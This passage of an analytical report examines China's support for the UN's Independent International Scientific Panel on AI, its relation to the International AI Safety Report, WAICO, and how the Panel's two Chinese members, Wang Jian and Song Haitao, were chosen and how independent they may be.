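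Their paper argues for official policy and was written with a state research grant for a project on AI cooperation among the BRICS group of large emerging economies. They still criticise the UN openly, complaining that responsibility for AI is scattered across its agencies, that most of its rules are voluntary, and that the search for consensus keeps sensitive subjects from being discussed. They cite the Panel's exclusion of military AI as an example and warn that a consensus confined to civilian uses could hold back effective governance. Even so, they call the creation of the Panel and the Global Dialogue important progress towards inclusive, institutional governance.

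Their definition fits what Chinese officials do. In late September 2026 a reporter asked Guo whether a new China-US AI Dialogue, a bilateral forum closer to what Washington prefers, marked a change in China's position. Guo repeated that the UN is the main channel and said that China would also talk directly to the American government, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The doctrine therefore does not commit China to using the UN for any particular question. An official can support the Panel as part of the main channel and still discuss the hardest questions about frontier AI with Washington.

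### Where China puts its own effort

China has put more visible work into the Group of Friends than into the Panel. Fu reported in May that in two years the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, which brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states. Another workshop, with the UN's department of economic and social affairs, was due in Zhejiang at the end of that month. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) reports that the May meeting in New York drew more than 120 representatives, and that its speakers included Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat. China also sent its vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, who promoted an open-source approach at the UN that day, according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026).

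China has invested more in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025 and which came into being in Shanghai in July 2026. In September, Fu described it to the Security Council as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited more countries to join. A year earlier, Ma had presented it as a response to the global South that would spread the benefits of AI and narrow the divide between countries.

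Chinese officials describe WAICO as a vehicle for cooperation, not a body that assesses evidence, so on paper it does not duplicate the Panel's work. Ma hoped that WAICO and the Global Dialogue would reinforce each other, but did not mention the Panel in that context. Although no Chinese official makes the link in these statements, if the Panel reported that developing countries urgently needed training, computing power and open models, China could present WAICO and its workshops as the answer to a need that independent scientists had identified.

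WAICO is also hard to reconcile with the main-channel doctrine. Jiang and Jiang warn that bodies outside the UN, especially ones that started earlier or have more like-minded members, could draw governments away from it. Their examples come from the European Union, the OECD and the G7, but the same argument applies to WAICO, which they do not discuss. A small foreign ministry with one or two officials working on AI may not have time for both WAICO and the UN.

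China has apparently given the Panel no money, since it does not seem to be on the list of donors in the first report. Bengio appealed for funds in June at the same meeting where China made its requests, and the Chinese delegate made no pledge. Spain, by contrast, offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting, and the members met in Madrid in April. Jiang and Jiang note that the UN relies on its members for staff, money and technical support, and that the main channel needs the backing of technologically advanced and wealthy states, a description that fits China.

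One donor list is limited evidence of China's support for the Panel. China already helps fund the Panel indirectly, because the Panel also draws on existing UN resources and China is the second-largest contributor to the UN's regular budget, after the United States. A large Chinese donation in the first year could also have raised doubts about the Panel's independence. Still, the lack of a donation suggests that funding the Panel was not a priority for Beijing, which found resources for a new international organisation in the same period.

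### Why China supports the Panel

No public document sets out Beijing's reasons, so any explanation is an inference from what officials have said and where China has spent its effort. The evidence best fits a wish to lead the developing countries. Capacity-building is the only request China made of the Panel in both February and June, and the Group of Friends and WAICO serve the same purpose. The General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building in July 2024, more than a year before the Panel existed, so China was asking the Panel to take up a programme China already had. A wish to lead would also explain why China wants the Panel to make recommendations, which developing countries could quote when they ask for help.

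Many of those countries want the same things as China for their own reasons. In June, Morocco asked the Panel to report what AI does for development as well as its risks, and Ethiopia, Uganda and Bangladesh all spoke about gaps in skills or computing power. China has an advantage because it can offer to meet some of this demand.

China may sincerely believe in universal membership, and its record is consistent with that. Chinese officials have called for a central UN role since 2023, and China has promoted the same position in smaller groups. Jiang and Jiang cite statements by the BRICS leaders in July 2025 and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security grouping, in September 2025. But universal membership also suits China, because developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly and China has no seat in the G7 or the OECD. Since both principle and interest would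 lead China to support the UN, its statements alone can't show which motivates it. A better test would be whether China still defended the UN's role after a Panel finding that embarrassed it.

The contrast with the United States has helped China. At the February vote the American delegate said that the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. China could appear as the defender of multilateralism simply by voting the same way as 116 other countries. Jiang and Jiang emphasise this contrast, describing American policy as preserving hegemony and Chinese policy as sharing benefits. Chinese diplomats imply it when they criticise exclusive "small circles" and say that AI must not become a game for rich countries.

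This was probably not China's original motive, though. Its initiative of October 2023 already favoured a body within the UN framework, and the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024. American opposition made China's support more valuable, but China would probably have backed the Panel anyway. It has not treated the Panel as a substitute for dealing with Washington either, as the bilateral dialogue shows.

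Another possibility is that China wants to control the agenda. Its delegates have asked the Panel to make one subject central, to produce recommendations and to interact with governments, and Jiang and Jiang count contributions to the wording of key documents and agendas as evidence of China's growing influence in the UN. Yet the European Union proposed nine topics for thematic briefs in June, and most other delegations also brought a list. Member states are supposed to express their views by lobbying in open meetings, and the co-chairs turned down the request for recommendations in front of everyone.

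China would also have easier ways to control an agenda. It proposed WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, while two of the Panel's 40 members are Chinese nationals and neither is a co-chair. The evidence therefore supports the view that China is trying to influence the Panel's agenda, but does not show that it is trying to control it. Public statements cannot rule out private pressure.

China seems to be concerned about risk, but this explains little of its support for the Panel. Guo's remarks in September, the new safety framework and Fu's call for human control all suggest that the government takes loss of control seriously. If that were a main reason for backing the Panel, Chinese delegates would probably have asked it for evidence on the subject, as Russia did. They may have felt no need, because Bengio was certain to raise it. The government may also prefer to handle frontier risk through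 domestic regulators, the Security Council (where China has a veto) and direct talks with the United States, since the two countries have most of the leading AI companies. The Panel's brief on loss of control gives China an opening to raise the subject there, and China's next statement to the co-chairs will show whether it does.

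## Does China treat the panel as a rival or a complement to the International AI Safety Report?

China takes part in both the Panel and the Report, and no Chinese official seems to have compared them in public. Its conduct suggests that it sees them more as complements than as rivals, but its diplomats promote only the Panel. The evidence is thin, because much of it is what Chinese officials and scholars have not mentioned.

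A government that saw the two as rivals would probably urge other states to rely on the Panel instead of the Safety Report. It might also withdraw its expert from the Safety Report, or argue that a project started at a British summit has no authority outside the countries invited there. A government that saw them as complements would keep experts in both and cite both. It might also favour having the Safety Report cover frontier risk and the Panel cover AI's wider effects. Taking part in both is the weakest of these signs, because China named its expert to the Safety Report before the Panel existed and keeping a nominee there takes little effort.

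### How the two bodies compare

| | The Panel | The Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit; Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Since 2026, emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities |
| Who picks the experts | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people, with due consideration to state nominations; the Assembly appoints them | The Chair picks the writers; each participating government, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate one adviser |
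| Who controls the text | The 40 members; no government or UN office approves it | The Chair and the writers; the nominated advisers only comment |
| China's part | Voted for the members; two are Chinese nationals | Nominates one adviser; Chinese scientists are also among the senior advisers |
| US position | Voted against the members; two American academics serve in a personal capacity | Had a nominee in July 2025; absent from the 2026 list |

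The two bodies differ more in which countries are involved than in how much freedom they give scientists. Every UN member state could vote on the Panel's membership and can question its co-chairs. The Safety Report began with a group of invited countries. The UK government's July 2025 notice lists 30 of them, and only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are in sub-Saharan Africa. Britain invited China, so Beijing cannot complain of being excluded. But a government that wants to lead developing countries can reach far more of them through the UN.

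The United States has moved away from both the UN panel and the Safety Report. It probably kept its place on the Safety Report's advisory panel until late 2025, since the UK government still counted 30 countries in a November update, one more than in the 2026 edition. Jiang and Jiang quote Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology chief, as telling the Security Council that Washington rejects any attempt by international bodies at centralised control and global governance of AI. He was talking about governance, not scientific reviews, so the remark does not by itself explain the missing nominee. The American record is still a useful comparison, because a government that wants nothing to do with one of these bodies can vote against it or stop sending an expert, and China has done neither.

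### Chinese experts in both camps

China's nominee in the July 2025 notice was Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out about five months after the Assembly created the Panel, and China was still among the countries with a nominated adviser. Two other Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, were senior advisers to that edition. Because China did not nominate them, their involvement is better evidence of Chinese scientists' views than of government policy.

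Zeng, China's adviser to the Safety Report, also helped to design the Panel. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, a profile from a British research programme, lists him as a member of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which proposed the Panel in 2024. He also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

He set out a fuller view in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025). The conference is a Beijing-based international organisation best known for its yearly meeting in Wuzhen, China. Zeng led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and contributors came from Chinese companies, state research institutes and foreign universities. The paper is not a government document, although it uses official Chinese phrases such as "a community with a shared future for humankind".

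The contributors recommended that the Panel take "a guiding and coordinating role" within the UN. Most of the detail concerned science communication, with the Panel gathering material from inside and outside the UN and helping to explain AI to the public in many languages. They also proposed that the Panel support a system to identify, classify and give early warning of frontier risks. Technical experts would discuss routine risks, specialised organisations would handle risks in particular sectors, and governments would hold high-level talks on the most serious ones. This would give the UN a task in the Safety Report's field, but the contributors did not propose replacing the report.

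They also reviewed others' work and credited the AI summits with fostering global consensus, citing the Bletchley Declaration, a ministerial statement and a set of company commitments from Seoul, and the Paris summit's statement on inclusive AI. They left out the Safety Report, although it came from the same summits. The omission is odd because the UK government expects nominees to promote the findings in their own countries. However, the contributors' praise for the summits suggests that they did not see the summits as a threat to the UN.

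In November 2026 the same programme began a yearly series on the risks of advanced AI with the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh again led the report, which leaves out military uses, as the Panel does. It covers much of the Safety Report's subject, including criminal misuse, threats to critical systems and loss of control, so a yearly assessment led from Beijing could compete with the Safety Report more directly than the Panel does.

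But it assesses how well 24 countries were prepared to govern frontier AI, and proposes joint work on safety evaluations, verification and incident reporting. The Panel and the Safety Report do neither. Its contributors include Zhang and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who was in the writing group for the Safety Report's November 2025 update. People who work on both projects are unlikely to see one as an attack on the other. The document also carries a disclaimer that its conclusions do not represent any country's position.

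Chinese scientists work with Bengio elsewhere too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) lists him on the steering committee with Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. Casper and Mindermann have both written for the Safety Report. Beijing may not have made any decision about this project, but it has apparently not kept its leading scientists out of work outside the UN.

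### What Chinese officials and scholars leave out

Chinese officials do not seem to mention the Safety Report when they praise the UN as the main channel for AI governance. One might expect scholars and state media to mention it, since they can discuss other institutions more freely than diplomats can.

Jiang and Jiang's paper examines the bodies that compete with the UN for governments' attention, but it does not name the Safety Report, either as a competitor or as a partner. It mentions the summits that produced the report only when noting that France announced €109 billion of AI investment on the eve of the Paris meeting.

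Jiang and Jiang even cite a proposal for how the two kinds of assessment could coexist. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published it in August 2024, while the Safety Report was still being written. Jiang and Jiang credit it to RAND, an American research organisation that also lists it among its publications. They report only its advice that the UN produce regular reports on the model of the IPCC, with deep involvement from member states, and omit its argument that several scientific assessments should work side by side.

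Jiang and Jiang's treatment of the OECD suggests how they might classify the Safety Report. They describe the OECD as a competitor that wants a dominant position in AI governance, but elsewhere in the paper they praise its 2024 agreement with the UN to carry out regular, evidence-based assessments of AI's risks and opportunities. They therefore treat the OECD as a competitor when it builds its own system and as a partner when it supplies the UN with expertise. By that standard the Safety Report would be a partner, because the Panel uses its evidence. This is an inference, since they do not discuss how the Safety Report should be classified.

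A commentary in Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) credits the Panel with moving AI governance from a competition of opinions to a consensus based on evidence. It describes earlier discussion as scattered across company safety reports, national regulations, standards bodies, academic papers and public opinion. This account omits the Safety Report, which had already brought much of that research together in two full editions.

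The UN encouraged this account. In its press release on the preliminary report, the United Nations (2026) called it "the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI opportunities, risks and impacts". The claim is defensible only because it specifies "global" and includes "opportunities". More than 100 experts had already contributed to the Safety Report's 2026 edition, but that edition is about risks and its advisory panel represents 29 countries. In its FAQ, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls its position "distinct and complementary", but also describes itself as the first global scientific body focused exclusively on AI. It contrasts its continuing work with "one-off reports", a description that does not fit the Safety Report, which has yearly editions.

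Chinese state media used similar language. China Daily (2026) described the preliminary report as an independent scientific assessment that gave member states a shared evidence base. A Chinese writer who relied on the UN's account would therefore think the Panel had no predecessor, without meaning to slight the Safety Report.

### Britain's question and Ressa's answer

When the Panel's co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026, Britain's delegate asked how the Panel would define its scope and avoid duplicating other work, including the Safety Report. The British delegate spoke immediately after China's, according to the automatic transcript from UN Transcripts.

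The co-chairs did not answer at first. Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, spoke instead about autonomous systems and cyberattacks. As the President of the General Assembly was closing the meeting, Ressa asked for the floor again and called the Safety Report one of the very significant sources of knowledge and consensus on AI's capabilities and risks. She said the Panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis and cited it in the preliminary report.

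This is the clearest public evidence that the Panel builds on the Safety Report instead of competing with it. It leaves open how the two should divide the subject, which was the main point of the British question. If the Panel repeats the Safety Report's work on frontier risk each year, governments will receive two overlapping texts. The overlap will be smaller if the Panel uses the Safety Report as a source and spends its time on subjects such as languages, farming and schools.

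China's delegate had no chance to respond to the question, and China's statement did not address it. The delegate asked the Panel to coordinate with the Global Dialogue, and the bloc whose statement China endorsed wanted the Panel to align with "existing UN initiatives" and avoid duplication. Both requests concern UN bodies, and neither covers how the Panel should work with anyone outside the UN.

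### Why silence is weak evidence

China's silence about the Safety Report is weak evidence of a snub, because most other countries that might have mentioned it at the June meeting didn't either. Thirteen of the 30 countries on Britain's July 2025 list spoke in their own name that day, and only Britain mentioned the Safety Report. The other twelve included France, South Korea, Switzerland and India, whose nominee to the Safety Report now sits on the Panel. Canada, where Bengio works, named two other initiatives outside the UN but not the Safety Report, which he chairs. That omission doesn't imply that Canada wants to replace the report.

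Most of the Chinese statements come from UN meetings or from press conferences about wider disputes, where diplomats have little reason to mention a report from another forum. Statements at the AI summits, where the Safety Report is part of the programme, would be a fairer test. If Chinese delegates ignored the report there while other delegations discussed it, that would be stronger evidence than their silence elsewhere.

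China's silence is equally weak evidence that it sees the two as complements. A government can tolerate a project without valuing it, and a diplomat who thought the Safety Report unhelpful might say nothing to avoid embarrassing the Chinese scientists involved. China did vote for the Panel's members, who included the Safety Report's chair, but this is also weak evidence because governments voted on all 40 names at once.

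The lack of criticism is somewhat more telling than the lack of praise, because Chinese officials readily attack arrangements they dislike, as their complaints about "small circles" show. They do not seem to have called the Safety Report a Western attempt to control the scientific debate, although they could easily point out that Britain hosts it and that its advisory panel represents fewer than a sixth of the world's countries.

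### Taking part in both, promoting one

China may therefore take part in both but give political weight only to the UN body. This would explain why a professor advises on the Safety Report, while a deputy foreign minister and two ambassadors have spoken in support of the UN process. It also fits Jiang and Jiang's definition of the main channel, which leaves room for other bodies as long as the UN connects them.

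Such a policy would have few drawbacks for China. An adviser to the Safety Report can comment on drafts and see early how leading scientists judge the newest systems, including Chinese ones. A nominee's participation does not commit a government to the findings, so Beijing does not have to defend them. China also has a nominee on the advisory panel, while the United States, the other leading AI power, does not. At the UN, China can show developing countries that it supports a body in which they all have a vote.

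However, the same pattern could arise without any policy. Diplomats in New York deal with the General Assembly, while people who work on AI safety deal with the Safety Report, and the two groups may never have discussed how the panel and the report fit together. If so, China has no position on the relationship, and its diplomats tend to talk about the UN when they are at the UN.

The Panel draws on the Safety Report for some of its evidence, which makes the two harder to separate. Chinese diplomats can call the Panel objective and professional without naming the Safety Report, but they cannot easily praise the Panel's science and reject one of its sources.

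### Proposals to divide, link or merge the two

The Carnegie proposal explains why two assessments could be useful. A process that includes every country gains political support but is slower. Broad coverage appeals to more governments but can make a report incoherent, and insisting on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information, which AI companies often hold privately. The proposal therefore calls for the UN to run a slower process with heavy government involvement, alongside other efforts with different strengths.

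The General Assembly did not create that kind of body, and the Panel resembles the Safety Report more than it resembles the IPCC. This weakens the case for having two assessments, which now rests mainly on their different subjects and the number of countries that support each.

The simplest way to keep both the Panel and the Safety Report useful is to divide the subject between them. The Safety Report has already narrowed its scope, partly because of the Panel. The Panel has not done the same, as its brief on loss of control shows, and it would have difficulty leaving out frontier risk because its mandate includes risks.

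The Panel and the International AI Safety Report already share sources and people. The UK government describes Bengio as a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, a separate group that advises the Secretary-General, so his links with the UN go beyond the Panel. Shared leadership makes coordination easier but makes the two assessments less independent, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between groups that had worked separately. A government that disliked a shared conclusion could also dismiss both as the work of one circle of scientists.

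No Chinese official appears to have proposed merging the panel with the Safety Report. The idea could still come up, because the report has no permanent host institution. Moving it to the UN would bring its evidence to all 193 member states and would fit China's position that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance.

The drawback would probably be a more cautious text on frontier risk. Bengio can settle disagreements among the Safety Report's writers and advisers, whereas the Panel's members look for wording that nearly all of them can accept. Ressa told the Assembly that such agreement pulls a text towards the centre, and called the preliminary report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Governments that want early warning of rare but severe dangers would have reason to keep a separate report whose chair can publish findings that some advisers dispute.

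China would also lose something in a merger, namely the right to choose an adviser without anyone else's approval.

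## Who are the two Chinese members, and how were they chosen?

Beijing names its own adviser for the Safety Report, but the Secretary-General chose the Panel's two Chinese members, Wang Jian and Song Haitao, from more than 2,600 applicants. Wang founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business, and Song runs an AI research institute in Shanghai. Both are known for helping build China's technology industry, and both hold posts with close ties to the state. No public document appears to show whether the Chinese government nominated either of them.

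### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required each candidate to fill in an online form and email a CV of no more than three pages, in English. Anyone who skipped either step was ineligible, so even a candidate with a government's backing had to apply personally. The work is unpaid. The UN wanted expertise in AI itself, including safety, in applied fields such as health, agriculture and smart cities, and in related subjects such as law and ethics, so a specialist in industrial AI was as eligible as a safety researcher.

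In the call, the UN repeated the promise of "due consideration" for government nominations but did not explain how governments should submit them.

Some governments organised their candidates anyway. In Algeria, officials asked for at least seven applications from each regional conference of universities and ten from a research directorate, according to the University of Jijel's *Call for applications independent international scientific panel on AI* (2025). The secretary-general of the higher education ministry was to approve the names before the candidates filled in the UN's form. The officials wrote about "officially" appointing Algerian experts to the Panel, although only the General Assembly could do that. No Algerian made the final list. China may have run a similar exercise through internal notices, but no record seems to be public.

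The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applications, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, issued on the day of the vote. He called the review independent. The resolution gave governments no part in it, but all three reviewers are UN bodies and now staff the Panel's secretariat. Guterres recommended about one applicant in 65.

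*AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres* (Lennon, 2026), a UN news story, reported that the list was announced on 4 February 2026, eight days before the vote. The list named 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. Only China, Germany and the United States had two members each, the most the rules allow.

Panel members do not always work in their country of nationality. Iran's member, Hoda Heidari, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Senegal's at Princeton and Egypt's in Zurich, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Wang and Song both work at Chinese institutions in China.

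Three days after the announcement, Yao, Xin and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) published a short analysis of the list, *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI*. They interpreted the list as a sign that AI research is shifting towards Asia, Africa and South America. The list is weak evidence for that, because geographic balance was one of the selection criteria. The analysis gives the two Chinese candidates' posts but does not discuss them further.

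### The vote and the two objections

The Assembly appointed all 40 members on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote. The Associated Press reported that European and Asian allies of the United States voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Uruguay, speaking for the bloc, regretted that anyone had called for a vote.

Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate, complained about "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel. She also said Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". In AP's report, she did not name China or any of the 40 members.

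Her complaint about transparency is partly fair. The UN published the criteria, the number of applicants and the names of the reviewing bodies, but it does not appear to have published a shortlist, the reasons for any choice or the names that governments put forward. Unsuccessful applicants can reasonably expect privacy, which justifies keeping most of this confidential. That argument is weaker for state nominations, because they are official acts that a government could be asked to defend.

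More openness would probably not have changed the American vote. Lovelace also told the Assembly that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", which is an objection to the Panel's existence rather than its membership. Her worry about authoritarian influence is at least indirectly about membership, but she offered no evidence about particular people.

Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, because he said Neznamov's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, raised a potential conflict of interest. According to the UN summary, the delegate was referring to "the expert nominated by the Russian Federation". No other speaker in the summary connected a member with a government's nomination, so there is more on record about the nomination of Russia's member than of China's members.

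The UN's summary describes Neznamov as managing the bank, which overstates his position. His official biography lists him as managing director for "human-centric AI" at Sberbank, one post in a very large company, and as chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. The Assembly was voting on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone and abstained.

### Wang Jian

Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and designed its architecture. The company, part of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, rents out computing power. In 2017 he set up a foundation for science and technology innovation, and since July 2023 he has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou that the provincial government helped found. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

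Wang's most prominent role in AI governance is at the World Internet Conference, which also published the safety papers that Zeng Yi led. In November 2024 the conference set up a committee on AI with more than 170 members and elected Wang as its chief chairman, according to China Daily. The committee works on technical standards, industry development, and AI safety and governance. Its other chairs include Zeng, the British computer scientist Wendy Hall, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a senior adviser to the Safety Report. Zhuang Rongwen, the head of China's internet regulator, chairs the conference itself.

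Chinese officials described the committee's purpose in two ways. At its first meeting, Zhuang presented it as a platform for consultation and international cooperation. The regulator announced that the committee would promote China's perspective on AI governance, according to Jiang and Cao (2024), *Wuzhen Summit*, in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. It could do both, since American companies such as the chipmaker AMD had delegates on the committee. Still, Wang came to the Panel as the head of a group that the regulator expected to argue China's case, while the Panel expects him not to speak for any government.

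His views on AI risk are harder to establish. The Panel's five-sentence biography of him mentions no publications or opinions. The committee's interest in safety does not show what its chairman thinks about loss of control. His speeches and writing, much of it in Chinese, would be better evidence.

### Song Haitao

Song runs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which he established in 2019 with support from the Shanghai municipal government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The fullest public account of his career is Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026), an English translation of an article by his own institute. The translation describes him as president of the university as well as of the institute, which seems to be a mistake.

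The institute's work is mostly applied. It has helped start more than 20 technology companies in six years, many of them in robotics and industrial AI. Song's team has helped draft more than 100 Chinese and international standards, and he co-leads a national working group on standards for humanoid robots. He also leads a centre in Shanghai that promotes industrial AI with partners from more than 30 countries.

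Some of that work concerns safety, including the centre's contribution to a proposed international standard on safety requirements for humanoid robots. Such standards typically deal with hazards like a machine injuring a person nearby. This knowledge is useful for a panel on the impacts of AI, but it differs from the study of autonomous systems that people can no longer control. The article does not mention any research or opinion by Song on frontier risk, though an article celebrating an appointment would not necessarily do so.

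Two details connect Song more directly to the Chinese state than anything in Wang's biography. He leads China's side of a BRICS working group on high-performance computing and AI, so he already represents his country in one international forum. His institute also credits him with "advocating for Chinese perspectives in international AI policy conversations". A university might write this about any prominent academic as a compliment, but the Panel's rules require Song to set aside the role of advocate for China.

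Song has since appeared at a Chinese government event as a member of the Panel. On 31 July 2026 China's mission to the UN briefed representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations on the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *中方在联合国举行2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议吹风会* (2026) identifies Song by his UN title and reports that he shared his impressions of the conference. Fu Cong used the briefing to promote WAICO. China Daily's English report does not mention Song.

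Song's appearance at the briefing is not evidence of misconduct. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, also spoke there, and scientists often describe conferences they have attended. Xinhua's report has only one sentence about Song and includes nothing he said about the Panel or WAICO. But diplomats in the audience saw a Panel member on the platform while China's ambassador presented Chinese policy, and some may have found it hard to tell in what capacity Song was there.

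### Did Beijing nominate them?

On its website, the UN answers the question of who nominated the members, but the answer covers only the Secretary-General's recommendation and the Assembly's appointment. *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* (Li, 2026), a China Daily article, gives the two men's names and posts but doesn't mention a nomination. Song's institute and the Fudan scholars don't mention one either.

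There are reasons to suspect that the government was involved. China belongs to the bloc that had asked for a meaningful part in nominations, and it would be odd for Beijing not to use a right its bloc had wanted. Both men run institutes that a local government helped to found, and Song represents China in a BRICS group. People in such posts would normally clear an unpaid three-year UN role with their superiors. Both seats also went to heads of institutes in China, although many Chinese AI researchers work at foreign universities.

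However, a formal nomination was not necessary. The UN had reason to want experts from a country that builds many of the leading AI systems, and a founder of one of China's main cloud companies would have been a strong applicant without government backing. The Secretary-General seems to have filled other seats without help from governments. The United States opposed the Panel, so it probably did not nominate the two Americans on it. Iran had told the Assembly that states should control the selection, but the Iranian on the Panel works at an American university.

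Chinese officials probably at least knew of the two applications and did not object. A formal nomination is plausible but unproven. China's vote for the single list of 40 is weak evidence of whether it nominated the two members. So is the lack of an announcement, because governments seldom publicise nominations of this kind and the UN did not publish them.

Knowing whether Beijing nominated Wang and Song would not settle whether they are independent. A nominated expert can be independent, and many governments nominate their best scientists for that reason. An expert can also depend on the state for a salary, a budget or permission to travel without being nominated. Wang and Song have those ties whether or not Beijing nominated them.

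### Zeng Yi and the earlier experts

Two of the 39 members of the UN's earlier High-level Advisory Body on AI were Chinese: Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law. Zeng studied brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and later turned to ethics and safety. He was a 2018–19 fellow of the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, alongside the Chinese philosophers Zhao Tingyang and Gan Chunsong, according to *Berggruen Institute Announces 2018-2019 Class of Fellows in U.S. and China*, a post on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way.

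Zhang still comments on the UN's work. In Li's article, she predicted that the Panel would give policymakers an objective and rigorous evaluation of AI. She also expected it to use its network to identify the key people in a global AI crisis and activate a coordinated response. The Assembly gave the Panel no such emergency role, so this is best read as one scholar's hope. Still, it shows that a Chinese expert close to the process saw the Panel as a safeguard against danger as well as a source of advice on development.

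It is much clearer who chose Zeng for the Safety Report than who chose Wang or Song for the Panel, because the UK government lists each adviser beside the country that nominated them. Canada, for example, nominated Mona Nemer, its chief science adviser. Readers can take these nominations into account when they judge the advisers' comments.

Beijing may not have chosen Wang and Song. The Secretary-General may have picked them from a longer list of Chinese applicants that included safety researchers, and with a limit of two per country he had to leave people out. It is not public whether Zeng applied. If Beijing did choose them, it may be sending a safety specialist to the body that studies risk and industrialists to the one where it wants to talk about development. That would fit China's requests to the Panel, which nearly all concern capacity-building, a subject where expertise in cloud computing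 and the transfer of technology to industry is useful.

### Builders or safety researchers?

On the public record, both Chinese members build technology more than they study its risks. This is not unusual on the panel. Neither American member is known mainly for safety research: Vipin Kumar uses AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer is a computational linguist. Tony Oweke noted in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. They are Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce.

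Nickel does not fit a simple division between builders and safety researchers. He is the only member whose official biography describes work on the alignment of frontier AI, which means trying to make the most capable systems act as people intend, and he does that work at a company that builds them. Companies hold much of the knowledge about these systems, so a panel that excluded their staff would know less.

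The Panel has to assess AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, so it needs members who understand data centres and factories. The choice of Chinese members, if China made it, would matter more if the Panel had few safety specialists, but with Bengio as co-chair it is unlikely to neglect safety. It does lack a Chinese member known for studying frontier risk, who could tell colleagues how Chinese developers and regulators handle it. Wang may be able to fill part of that gap through his committee, which includes Zeng.

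### Would Ukraine's test apply to them?

Ukraine is at war with Russia and had political reasons to oppose any expert linked to the Russian state. But its argument that a person who holds a post in a state institution may have a conflict of interest still deserves an answer, because it applies beyond Russia.

Taken literally, that test would exclude both Chinese members, since the Shanghai government backs Song's institute and a provincial government backs the lab Wang directs. It would also exclude many others, such as Qinghua Lu of Australia, who works for the national science agency, CSIRO, and Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs a committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Professors at public universities would be in doubt too. Governments pay for much of the world's research, and a rule that excluded everyone they employ would leave the Panel with people from companies and private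 universities, most of them in rich countries.

A narrower test is whether a member's employer gains or loses money depending on what the Panel reports. Neznamov would fail it because his employer, Sberbank, develops and sells AI, but so would the four employees of American companies. Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts* reported that members were expected to be independent of businesses as well as governments. Oweke doubts this is achievable because some of the companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

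Wang's and Song's biographies don't include enough information to tell whether either would fail this narrower test. Wang does not list a current post at Alibaba, but as a founder he may still own shares. Alibaba develops some of China's leading AI models, so a Panel finding in favour of open-source models, for instance, could help the company. Song's institute has helped to launch robotics companies, and he or the institute may hold stakes in some of them. The Panel's rules require members to disclose such interests.

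The Chinese members differ from someone at Meta or Microsoft in the non-financial pressure they can face. A company cares about a limited set of findings and can dismiss an employee who offends it. The Chinese government has views on most of the Panel's subjects, including human rights and surveillance, and it has influence over a scientist's funding, promotion and freedom to travel, not just over one job. Members from other authoritarian states who live at home are in a similar position. This pressure is a reason to look carefully at how the Panel handles disagreement among its members, but it doesn't show that Wang or Song has followed instructions, and no one appears to have produced evidence that either has.

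## How does the panel reach its findings, and where could a government's choice of experts matter?

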